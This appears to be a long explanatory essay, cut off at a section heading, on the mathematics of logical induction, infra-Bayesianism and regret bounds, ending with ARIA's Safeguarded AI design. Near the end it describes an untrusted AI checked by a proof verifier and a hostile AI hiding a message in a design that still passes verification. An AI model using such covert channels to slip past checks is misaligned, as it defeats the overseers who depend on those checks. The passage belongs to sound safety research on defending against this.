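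With one sentence and two traders, the calculation is short. Suppose that at price $p$ one trader orders $0.2 - p$ shares and has weight 1/2, while the other orders $0.8 - p$ shares and has weight 1/4. The firm's order is

$$\tfrac12(0.2 - p) + \tfrac14(0.8 - p) = 0.3 - 0.75p,$$

which is zero at $p = 0.4$. The price is a compromise that lies closer to the view with more weight. Now replace them with one trader that buys a share below 50 cents and sells a share at 50 cents or more. Below 50 cents the rule pushes the price up to 1, and otherwise it pushes it down to 0, so it never comes to rest. The continuity condition excludes such traders.

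A computer can only approximate a fixed point, so the algorithm accepts prices at which the firm could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm's total gain therefore stays below one dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

In the example of the digits of π, the patient buyer is on the list with some tiny weight. The price can stay at 5 cents only if other traders in the firm sell what the buyer buys and lose what it gains. They can't do this for ever, because their combined losses can't exceed $2.

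### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proved several dozen theorems about logical inductors, mostly by assuming that the prices lack some good property and then describing a trader that would profit from the defect.

For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging forever between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without holding more than one share. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the rest obey the ordinary laws of probability. Abram Demski had already published a computable method with this limiting property in 2012.

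The bigger advance was in timing. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ whose proofs may be enormously long. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

which means that the price of the $n$th theorem is close to 1 by day $n$ once $n$ is large enough, however much later its proof appears. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input at once. For each input, one can prove the fact by running the program. The theorem says that the market will come to price "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 by day $n$, even if the program needs a million more days to finish. The prices of the three separate outputs will also add up to about 1, although nobody yet knows which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust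 the unproved results of Srinivasa Ramanujan after checking enough of them.

Other theorems concern calibration. If a market prices infinitely many sentences in a sequence at about 80%, and the proportion of these that are true settles, it settles at 80%. The proportion does not always settle. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right price for each sentence is 50%, yet after a large true block, nearly all the sentences priced at 50% so far have turned out true. A stronger theorem avoids this problem when the answers to earlier sentences arrive in time to inform the prices of later ones.

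Since the language can describe programs, it can also describe the market's own prices. This matters for agents like Emmy, who have to reason about themselves. For example, a sentence can state that its own price on day $n$ will be below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

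The self-trust theorem relates present prices to future ones. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Given that the later price of $\varphi$ will be above 95%, its probability now is at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold because the paradoxical sentences would make it false with a sharp one. A system that keeps reasoning needs some grounds for trusting its later conclusions, and Gödel's work in the 1930s showed that formal proof can't provide the strongest such grounds.

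The definition of logical induction probably captures something real about reasoning, because it leads to many desirable properties that its designers did not build in. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed the algorithm to have just two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten others followed. Earlier proofs had shown that no method could have all 17, so some of the remaining five were out of reach.

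### Running time, convergence and decisions

The algorithm that achieves this generality is too slow for anyone to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". To test one candidate list of prices, it checks every way of marking the sentences on offer true or false. With 100 sentences there are about $10^{30}$ ways, and it may have to test a vast number of lists.

Convergence is also slow. Suppose the patient buyer of π shares is 20th on the list of traders and never loses as much as $1. Its versions have a combined weight of about one in a million. The firm's gain stays below $1 and the other traders' losses stay within $2, so the buyer's weighted profit can't exceed $3. That is about $3.1 million before weighting, or 63 million shares at an average gain of 5 cents. By this argument, the market could misprice up to that many settled digits. The figure would be a million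 times larger for trader number 40, and a program that does anything useful would be much further down the list. A trader that reinvested its winnings would correct the price sooner, but it would still have to wait for calculations that keep getting longer.

A better algorithm could improve on these figures, but no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could compute a deadline for each sentence and margin, such that the price of any provable sentence would be within that margin of 1 after the deadline. Then another program could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever misses a deadline. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to less than 1, by another of the theorems, so it eventually misses a deadline. But logicians have known since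 the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. One could take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on day 23 or throughout the first billion days, and still have a logical inductor. A given algorithm may have sensible prices early on, but the criterion doesn't guarantee it.

This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the prices to make decisions, as an AI system would have to. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 30 cents and a share in an unsettled sentence. We can't tell from the theorems how many times it will choose wrongly because of bad prices, or how much it will lose. A guarantee of being right in the limit is of little use if one mistake could be fatal. Garrabrant and colleagues say plainly that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm, and they prove no bound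 on regret, the kind of guarantee that infra-Bayesianism is meant to supply. A user also can't direct the algorithm towards the question that matters for a decision, because it works through patterns by brute force.

Emmy's choice between $5 and $10 also remains a problem. Before the deductive process has shown that she takes the $10, the market can still assign a price to what would happen if she took the $5, which is some progress on 0/0. But no theorem guarantees that such prices are reasonable, and Garrabrant and colleagues list questions of this kind among their open problems.

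"Logical Induction" (2016) compares its algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which, like AIXI, no real computer could run. Statisticians nevertheless get good results from methods that combine many predictors in a similar way, and the hope was that logical induction would inspire practical methods too. The paper describes a possible test, which had not been run. It would take a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, approximate the stable prices, and check whether the result picks up logical patterns.

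### What was old and what was new

Most of the ingredients were standard. They included Dutch books, polynomial time, Brouwer's theorem, Solomonoff's work from 1964, and Haim Gaifman's definition, from the same year, of coherent probabilities on logical sentences. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a prediction market as a learning algorithm in 2012. Defensive forecasting, a technique from the 2000s, was a precursor to the method of finding prices. It chooses each forecast so that a continuous betting strategy can't profit from it.

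The new idea was to apply all this to every sentence of a logical language at once, using traders that correct market prices instead of predicting the world. Each program in Solomonoff's theory has to predict everything that comes next, whereas a trader can contribute a single observation, such as that two prices should add up to 1. Traders also respond to prices that their own orders help to set. Because those orders vary continuously with prices, there are always prices consistent with the orders they produce.

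Someone who knows logic and complexity theory already has most of the background needed to understand the logical induction criterion. The later theorems require more custom terms, including "deferral functions", "logically uncertain variables" and "divergent weightings". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the criterion and its main consequences for readers who want only the main idea.

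### Later uses

The most substantial later use of logical induction is an attempt to extend it from beliefs to choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a sequence of decisions and observes only the reward of the option it picks. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward. As in logical induction, it covers every hypothesis computable within a time limit.

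The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Also, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of its predictions.

Suppose each day an agent can choose either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a new, very distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which doesn't help if the calculation is infeasible. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed reward and predicts 0.6. Its predictions are always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and must eventually both expect and receive at least 0.6 on average. If the agent can't guess the digits better than chance, it must therefore take the guaranteed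 reward almost every time.

The theory also handles a choice that leads an all-knowing agent into contradiction. The first option always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would pick the first option would expect 1 from the second and switch, contradicting what it knew. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues does not know its choice in advance. It learns from its rewards that switching pays nothing, and in the long run it takes the 1/2 almost every time.

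This fills part of the gap between probabilities and decisions, but again only in the limit, and only for an agent that considers just its next reward. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a particular conjecture. The work did spread beyond MIRI, since Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses logical induction in connection with programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A proof search either succeeds or fails within the allotted time, but a logical inductor could, before the search ends, give a probability that the opponent will cooperate.

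*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses bets to train language models to be consistent. It trains the model against an adversary that learns to find combinations of the model's stated probabilities that would lose money. The paper cites logical induction as related work for the idea of testing beliefs against traders with limited computing power. Its approach is similar to the practical test that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016, with a language model in place of the market, but it does not use their logical induction algorithm.

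## Infra-Bayesianism

Logical induction has no regret bound. Kosoy and Appel wanted such bounds for an agent when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, and they began by changing the definition of a hypothesis.

### Why the true world is never on the list

An agent in Emmy's position would need an exact model of itself to model its world exactly. It can't have an exact model of itself because it has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent as a whole. Kosoy told Filan that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

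Another argument, which doesn't depend on size, involves an agent that reads a prediction of its next action and then does the opposite. No prediction it could read would be right. Two agents that try to predict each other have a similar problem. A powerful agent may have an exact model of a weaker one, but usually they can't both have exact models of each other.

A Bayesian agent can only consider hypotheses that it can compute, so it is certain from the start that the world is simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief". Adding more hypotheses doesn't help, because the agent must be able to compute those too.

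### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits could be anything, including a pattern that no program can compute. A single probability distribution can't express this, because it also assigns probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. The set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0 can.

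That set is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members). For one coin toss, a credal set is a range, such as a chance of heads from 30% to 45%. An ordinary distribution is a credal set with one member.

The members of a credal set usually disagree about how much an action will pay. The agent takes the lowest of their answers, so that the value of a payoff $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ is

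$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

and it chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose someone pays it £1 for each bit it guesses correctly. It guesses 0 for every even-numbered bit and always wins. For the odd-numbered bits it can toss a fair coin, which will be right half the time as long as nothing in the environment can foresee the toss. The agent can therefore count on an average of 75p a bit, however complicated the odd-numbered bits are.

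Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't simply average over all the distributions in the set. But the average is a single distribution, which again makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. If it treats them as fair coin tosses, the agent will sell for 51p a ticket that pays £1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1. If those bits are all 1, it loses 49p every time. A more sophisticated average would let the agent learn that pattern, but the agent would still fail on some more complicated one, as the learner in the earlier coin example did with the doubling runs. The worst-case agent won't sell the ticket for less than £1.

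An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each of them a credal set. If the truth lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and use it. This still assumes realizability, but in a much weaker form, because a hypothesis can be true without describing everything. Including the hypothesis that anything might happen always satisfies the assumption, but an agent that relies on that hypothesis has no useful guarantee. The mathematics doesn't supply hypotheses that are both true and informative, so someone still has to find them.

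### An urn that upsets the plan

Credal sets cause trouble when agents revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. An example uses the urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent gets $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so, has to name red or black, and gets $1 if it names the right colour.

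The agent can make its plan before the draw. Let $b$ be the fraction of balls that are black, which is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so the yellow fraction is $2/3 - b$. The chances of being paid are

$$\text{name black: } b + \left(\tfrac23 - b\right) = \tfrac23, \qquad \text{name red: } \tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac23 - b\right) = 1 - b.$$

Naming black pays with probability 2/3 whatever the mix of balls. Naming red could pay with probability as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, so the agent plans to name black.

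Now the ball is drawn and it isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' law to each distribution in the set separately. The chance of red becomes $\frac13/(\frac13 + b)$, which is lowest when all 60 unknown balls are black, at 1/3. The chance of black becomes $b/(\frac13 + b)$, which is zero if none of them are. The agent compares these worst cases and now names red, even though its plan already took into account that the ball might not be yellow.

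This inconsistency can cost money. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would pay up to 33 cents before the draw to have someone else name black for it.

Naming black was a hedge. It does badly if the urn has no black balls, but then all 60 unknown balls are yellow, so the agent had a 2/3 chance of being paid anyway. An agent that updates each distribution separately stops taking the yellow balls into account, and so loses its reason for naming black.

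The remedy is to record, for each possible urn, what the agent would have earned from the excluded branch. For an urn with black fraction $b$, this is $2/3 - b$. The agent adds this constant to the original probability of the colour it names, without rescaling the probabilities of red and black to sum to 1.

| Contents besides 30 red | Red, updated separately | Black, updated separately | Constant | Red, with constant | Black, with constant |
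|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 black, 60 yellow | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 black, 30 yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 black, 0 yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With the constants the worst cases are again 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, and the agent keeps to its plan.

Under the repaired rule, if a yellow ball had paid nothing, the constants would all be zero, and red would be the right choice both before and after the draw. So two agents with the same beliefs about the urn, who hear the same words, should name different colours if they were playing for different prizes. Bayesian updating depends only on the agent's prior beliefs and what it observes, but Kosoy told Filan that the infra-Bayesian update also depends on the agent's utility function (a measure of how much it values each outcome) and on what the agent would have done if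 the event had not happened.

Ellsberg observed that many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The worst-case rule justifies both preferences, which no single probability for black can do.

### A-measures and infradistributions

Each urn in the table now comes with probabilities that needn't sum to 1 and a constant. Kosoy and Appel call such a pair an a-measure. Formally it is $(\lambda\mu, c)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution and $\lambda$ and $c$ are numbers that are zero or more. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

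$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + c.$$

The scale factor $\lambda$ represents how likely the agent was to end up in this branch, and $c$ represents the expected payoff from the other branches. In the urn with 30 black and 30 yellow balls, $\lambda$ is 2/3, $\mu$ gives red and black a chance of 1/2 each, and $c$ is 1/3.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures that meets some further technical conditions. The value $h(f)$ of a payoff $f$ is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it, scaled so that a sure payoff of 0 has value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1. The urn's a-measures already meet this condition. A sure win is worth $\frac13 + b + (\frac23 - b) = 1$ in every urn, and a sure loss is worth $\frac23 - b$, which is 0 in the worst case. In other examples the update rule has to shift and rescale the values. A credal set is the special case in which every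 $\lambda$ is 1 and every $c$ is 0.

Kosoy prefers a description that drops the sets and keeps only the function $h$. Probability distributions are useful mainly for calculating expected values. An ordinary expectation is linear, so the value of a half-and-half mixture of two payoffs is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, $h$ only has to be monotone, so that a larger payoff never has a lower value, and concave, so that a half-and-half mixture may be worth more than the average of the two values but never less.

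In the urn example, a combination of two bets is worth more than either bet alone. Before the draw, a $1 bet on black has a worst-case value of zero, and so does a $1 bet on yellow. Combining half of each bet pays 50 cents if the ball is black or yellow. The urn holds 60 such balls whatever the mix, so the combination has a worst-case value of 33 cents.

The two descriptions are equivalent by a standard result called Legendre–Fenchel duality. The a-measures correspond to the straight lines that lie on or above a concave curve on a graph, and taking the lowest line at each point recovers the curve.

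### Agents that face a predictor

The constant also matters in some puzzles that agent foundations researchers had debated for years. In counterfactual mugging, Omega, an imaginary being that can predict everything the agent does, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, and one of refusing is worth nothing. After seeing heads, an agent that forgets about tails will refuse, while one that still counts the $500,000 it expected from the tails branch will pay.

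Newcomb's problem needs an extra step. Omega offers two boxes, and the agent may take the first alone or both. The second holds $1,000. The first holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The agent can't have an exact model of Omega, so its hypothesis allows Omega to make any prediction. Under this hypothesis, a false prediction would also bring the agent an infinite reward.

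No observation ever contradicts this assumption, absurd as it sounds, because Omega never makes a false prediction. The assumption also ensures that the worst case is always one in which Omega is right. The agent's worst case is therefore $1 million if it takes only the first box and $1,000 if it takes both. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural version in which a false prediction leads to an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

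Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves "at least a very large class" of such problems. Her claim assumes that the agent meets the problem repeatedly and that its prior includes the right hypothesis. The method also fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first box is transparent, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent never sees it full and can never prove Omega wrong. Kosoy and Appel call the condition that rules out such cases pseudocausality. Adding a little randomness to the agent's actions avoids this failure, though Kosoy called this "a little hacky".

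### Regret against a worst case

Kosoy wanted the theory to yield regret bounds, which require learning and not just correct hedging as in the urn example. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines the setting. In each round an agent picks an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$, and earns a reward $r(a, o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ assigns each action a credal set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions. The environment can use any distribution in the set, switch to a different one each round, and base its choice on everything the agent has done so far.

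Write $f^M(a)$ for the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $M$. The best that $M$ guarantees in a round is the maximum of $f^M(a)$ over all actions. The regret of an algorithm $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is its largest possible shortfall against that guarantee:

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ fits } M}\Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

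where $\theta$ stands for an environment.

Suppose that under $M$, one slot machine pays £1 with a chance of at least 60% on every pull, and that $M$ puts no limits on how often a second machine pays. Playing only the first machine guarantees an average of at least 60p a pull. If the first machine pays exactly 60% of the time and the second never pays, a gambler who uses 10 of 100 pulls on the second earns £54 on average, £6 less than the guarantee. If the first machine pays 80% of the time, a gambler who averages 70p a pull has beaten the guarantee, although staying with the first machine would have averaged 80p.

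This standard is weaker than the usual one for environments that may be hostile, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because the usual standard can be hopeless. Tian and colleagues had described environments in which regret against the best fixed policy must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

One objection is that most environments are not adversarial, so an agent that plans for the worst will miss easy gains. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the gambler also considers the hypothesis that the first machine pays at least 80% of the time, and it is true, the gambler's average will approach 80p. This answers much of the objection, but the agent is still not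 guaranteed to benefit from patterns that none of its hypotheses describes.

### Which problems an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy's paper takes up 83 pages of the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading conference in the mathematics of machine learning. One of their motivating examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are fairly good at describing its movements and the objects it handles, but they can't describe the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot.

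Such an agent has to earn rewards while learning which hypotheses are true. The main tool for analyzing this is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the agent has an estimate of how the environment behaves. The coefficient measures how much regret the agent could suffer, even with the best choice of actions, if the true hypothesis were so close to the estimate that the agent couldn't tell the two apart from the results.

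Credal sets make closeness a one-way relation. The hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 30% and 70% fits anything a fair coin does. The hypothesis that the coin is fair doesn't fit everything that a coin with a drifting bias might do. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate lies outside the hypothesis, and ignore how much room the hypothesis leaves. They also replace the sharp cutoff between near and far hypotheses with a gradual one, and call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Their algorithm has regret of at most

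$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the coefficient when "near" means within about $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ limits the total error of the estimates, $\alpha$ limits how far they overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the chance that either limit fails.

The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy trace partly to the work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept straying from a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit until its wealth exceeded that total, which is impossible. Another bettor profits whenever the market's estimate of the reward is too high.

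For a finite number of hypotheses $|\mathcal{H}|$, the total error is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure ($\delta = 0.01$), this limit is about 12, where the error in one round can be as large as 1. The limit does not depend on the number of rounds. Garrabrant and colleagues could not give such a figure because their market has to handle every efficient trader rather than only a finite list of hypotheses.

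Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times $T^p$ for some $p$ less than 1, so that average regret per round falls to zero at a polynomial rate. The problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and good enough estimates exist. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, the problem is not learnable.

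How fast regret must grow is less clear. When the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the algorithm's regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, but the lower bound rules out only growth slower than $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, these rates give regret of about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and the regret added by estimation.

### Two bounds with numbers

Appel and Kosoy worked out two special cases. The first is the robust linear bandit, a repeated choice in which $Z$ numbers specify each hypothesis through linear equations. Kosoy had proved in 2024 that regret grows no faster than $Z^2\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms and some quantities that depend on the geometry of the problem. The new bound replaces $Z^2$ with $Z$, which matches the dependence on $Z$ in the ordinary theory. When $Z = 20$, the new bound is about 20 times smaller.

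The second case is closer to what people usually mean by an agent. It moves among $S$ states by choosing among $A$ actions, in episodes of $H$ steps, and the state and action at each step determine a credal set for the next state and the reward. Over $T$ episodes with a total reward of about 1 at most in each, regret is at most

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

up to logarithms and constants. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$.

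This is a clear improvement, but only after a very large number of episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound falls below the trivial one (losing everything in every episode) only after about 400,000 episodes. On the same reward scale, it is lower than the earlier bound only once $T$ exceeds $S^7 A$, or 40 million episodes. Including constants and logarithms would change both figures, and actual performance could be much better than the bound.

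The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, so a working robot couldn't use it yet. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm has regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.

### Predicting without naming one answer

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem, without rewards or probabilities. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each case, and the learner also predicts a set. One of Kosoy's examples is a car whose movements obey the laws of physics but whose driver may do anything. Another is a Python file, where "2=" at the start can only be followed by another "=", but "2==" can be followed by many symbols. The COLT *Conference Program* lists her talk on the paper for 30 June 2026.

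If $\alpha$ is the predicted set, $y$ the label that occurs and $h^*(x)$ the true set of possible labels for case $x$, the prediction is correct when

$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its prediction leaves out the label that occurs, and an underconfidence mistake if its prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. A learner that always predicted "anything" would never be overconfident but could be underconfident every time.

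Kosoy proved that, with finitely many labels, the best learner's mistakes over $N$ rounds against the worst possible sequence either stay below a fixed number, grow like $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithms, or can occur in every round. The $\sqrt{N}$ case does not arise in ordinary online learning, where each case has one correct label.

A version of one of her examples illustrates the middle case. A town has infinitely many junctions. Drivers may turn left or right at every junction except one, where they may only turn right, and the learner doesn't know which one that is. Each round, the learner sees a junction, predicts which turns are legal, and then sees one car turn. If it predicts "right only" and the car turns left, it has made a mistake but learned that this junction isn't the special one. If it predicts "either" at the special junction, it has also made a mistake, but the car's right turn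 doesn't reveal it.

A sensible learner says "either" until it has seen $\sqrt{N}$ cars turn right at a junction and none turn left, where $N$ is the number of rounds. It then says "right only" until a car turns left. Over 10,000 rounds, it can be wrong at most 100 times at the special junction before it switches. It can also switch wrongly at up to 100 other junctions, since each wrong switch takes 100 rounds, so it makes at most 200 mistakes in total. Kosoy's theorem shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

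The same three possibilities had appeared in apple tasting, a problem where the learner finds out whether it was right only when it gives a particular one of its two answers. Kosoy showed how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous problem with the same best mistake bound, which explains why the possibilities are the same.

This paper is further from the original goal than Appel and Kosoy's. Its hypotheses give sets of labels instead of sets of probability distributions, and Kosoy lists the probabilistic version among the open questions. The paper also assumes that the true set-valued hypothesis is in the learner's class. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods won't work without it.

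### Physicalism and superimitation

Standard theories of learning describe an agent by its inputs and outputs, with no physical world around it. Kosoy told Filan that human values may not fit that description. Someone who wants a distant friend to be well, for example, cares about the friend and not just about receiving cheerful messages.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel proposed a theory for agents that think of themselves as part of the universe. The agents' hypotheses describe the results of computations and the state of the physical world together. An operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out, roughly, which computations the universe runs.

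The idea behind it is to ask what would be different if a computation had a different result. If 7 × 8 were 54, a calculator working out 7 × 8 would show different digits, while a stone next to it would be the same. So the calculator runs the computation and the stone doesn't. An agent is also a computation, and can use the same test to find itself in the universe.

Computational superimitation, earlier called PreDCA, is an alignment proposal built on this theory. The AI would find the computations in the universe that are agents, identify its user among them, infer the user's goals, and pursue those goals more capably than the user can. The proposal is Kosoy's best guess at how to build an aligned AI, but she wants the theory to be far more developed, and researchers to have tested it on scaled-down models, before anyone builds a superintelligent AI that way.

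The proposal needs a definition of an agent that includes people but excludes thermostats and companies, and a way to infer goals from behaviour that is often confused or mistaken. An error in either could leave a very capable AI serving the wrong goals. No theorem in the two conference papers addresses these steps, so the part of infra-Bayesianism most directly meant to make AI safe has the least published support from outside specialists.

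### How custom the mathematics is

Much of infra-Bayesianism already existed in other fields. Its entry in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopaedia, classes it as part of imprecise probability, a field that already used credal sets. Economists had also long used worst-case choice. Kosoy told Filan that she had probably only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she came up with infra-Bayesianism.

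The update rule isn't new either. Kosoy credits an equivalent rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1993, though they described beliefs as rankings of actions and didn't use a-measures. She says the main novelty is in combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by acting and receiving rewards, and in the consequences for predictors and physicalism.

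Other researchers were working on problems related to Kosoy and Appel's. Some in reinforcement learning were already studying robust decision processes, where each action leads to a set of possible distributions, although most assumed that the agent could train in an accurate simulation. Tian and colleagues were studying games between two opponents. Their bound applies to infra-Bayesian agents because a worst-case environment is mathematically the same as an opponent.

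Kosoy also doubts that the update rule was necessary. An agent can avoid updating by choosing its whole policy in advance and following it, as the agent with the urn could have done. She now thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice. She is also unsure how general an infradistribution needs to be. The early results on learning pointed to a class narrower than credal sets, but physicalism seems to work better with infradistributions that are not credal sets.

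The conference papers fit this view. Appel and Kosoy use credal sets, which they call "imprecise beliefs", and don't need a-measures or the 1993 update rule. Kosoy announced the work on LessWrong in April 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but the published title uses the standard word "robust" instead. A reviewer who knew bandits and regret bounds could judge the paper without reading the original posts. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction to the theory, also stays with credal sets for its first four parts and introduces more general objects only in the fifth, for Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

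The framework-specific knowledge therefore lies mostly in general infradistributions, the treatment of predictors and physicalism. A researcher who has worked on regret bounds for credal sets could move to robust reinforcement learning fairly easily and still use most of what they had learned, while one who had spent the same years on the bridge transform could use much less.

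## The world-modelling mathematics of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's theorists work on describing an agent's surroundings, whereas infra-Bayesianism is about how an agent should learn and act. They want a description precise enough for a simple program to check a proof that the agent won't cause harm there, even if nobody understands or trusts the agent.

### An untrusted AI and a trusted checker

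Dalrymple set out the original design in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024). AI assistants help experts write a world model and a specification, and people review every change. An AI system then trains a controller, such as one for a power grid. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under all the conditions the model allows, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof passes, operators install the controller but never connect the grid to the large AI systems that produced it.

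One of Dalrymple's sample specifications is

$$P(\text{the controller harms someone whom inaction would have spared}) < 10^{-4}.$$

A storm that would have cut off a hospital anyway doesn't count against the controller. A controller that never does anything would pass, so a useful specification also has to include what the controller should achieve.

Dalrymple limited the AI systems that help with the model to roughly human ability, but allowed the ones that search for proofs to be far more capable. This makes sense because people have to judge the model, whereas a program checks the proofs.

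Some controllers may be too complicated to prove safe in advance, so Dalrymple suggests a check that runs during operation. Before each action, a fast verifier has to show that a simple backup controller could very probably bring the system back to safety after that action. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, since the previous check showed that it could very probably restore safety. For a water tank, the backup might shut the inlet valve.

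Many designs may meet the same specification, so a hostile AI could pick one that carries a hidden message and still provide a valid proof. In a mid-2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple proposes adding tie-breakers. Someone who wants a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency might also ask for the smoothest shape, then the most even curvature, and so on through about 50 criteria, until the AI can prove that there is only one best design. He guesses that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

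### One language for many kinds of model

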